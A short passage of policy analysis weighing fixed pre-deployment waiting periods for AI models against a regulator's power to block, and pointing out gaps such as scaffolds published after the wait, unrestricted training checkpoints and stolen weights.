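Lifland concedes that officials cannot avoid making contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own gain. A fixed waiting period leaves less to officials' discretion than the power to block does, because everyone knows its length in advance.

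### Capabilities that a wait misses

Suppose training ends on 1 March and a 90-day waiting period ends on 30 May. On 1 September, somebody publishes a scaffold that takes the model past a danger threshold. By then the model has been helping to build its successor for 94 days. Testers could not have tried the scaffold during the waiting period because it did not exist yet. If the scaffold only revealed an ability the model already had, a longer wait might have helped, but only if testers had tried new methods.

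Amodei's clause also starts the wait too late to cover checkpoints made during training, because it counts from when the run ends. If a capability appeared on day 30 of a 100-day run, the model's checkpoints would be unrestricted for the remaining 70 days. annawang's version covers checkpoints from the start. Neither would protect against theft, since a thief could use stolen weights without waiting out the 90 days.

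A regulator could restart the waiting period whenever a new tool or scaffold sharply raised a model's scores. Researchers who relied on the model would then lose access to it, and the model they went back to might gain just as much from the same tool or scaffold.
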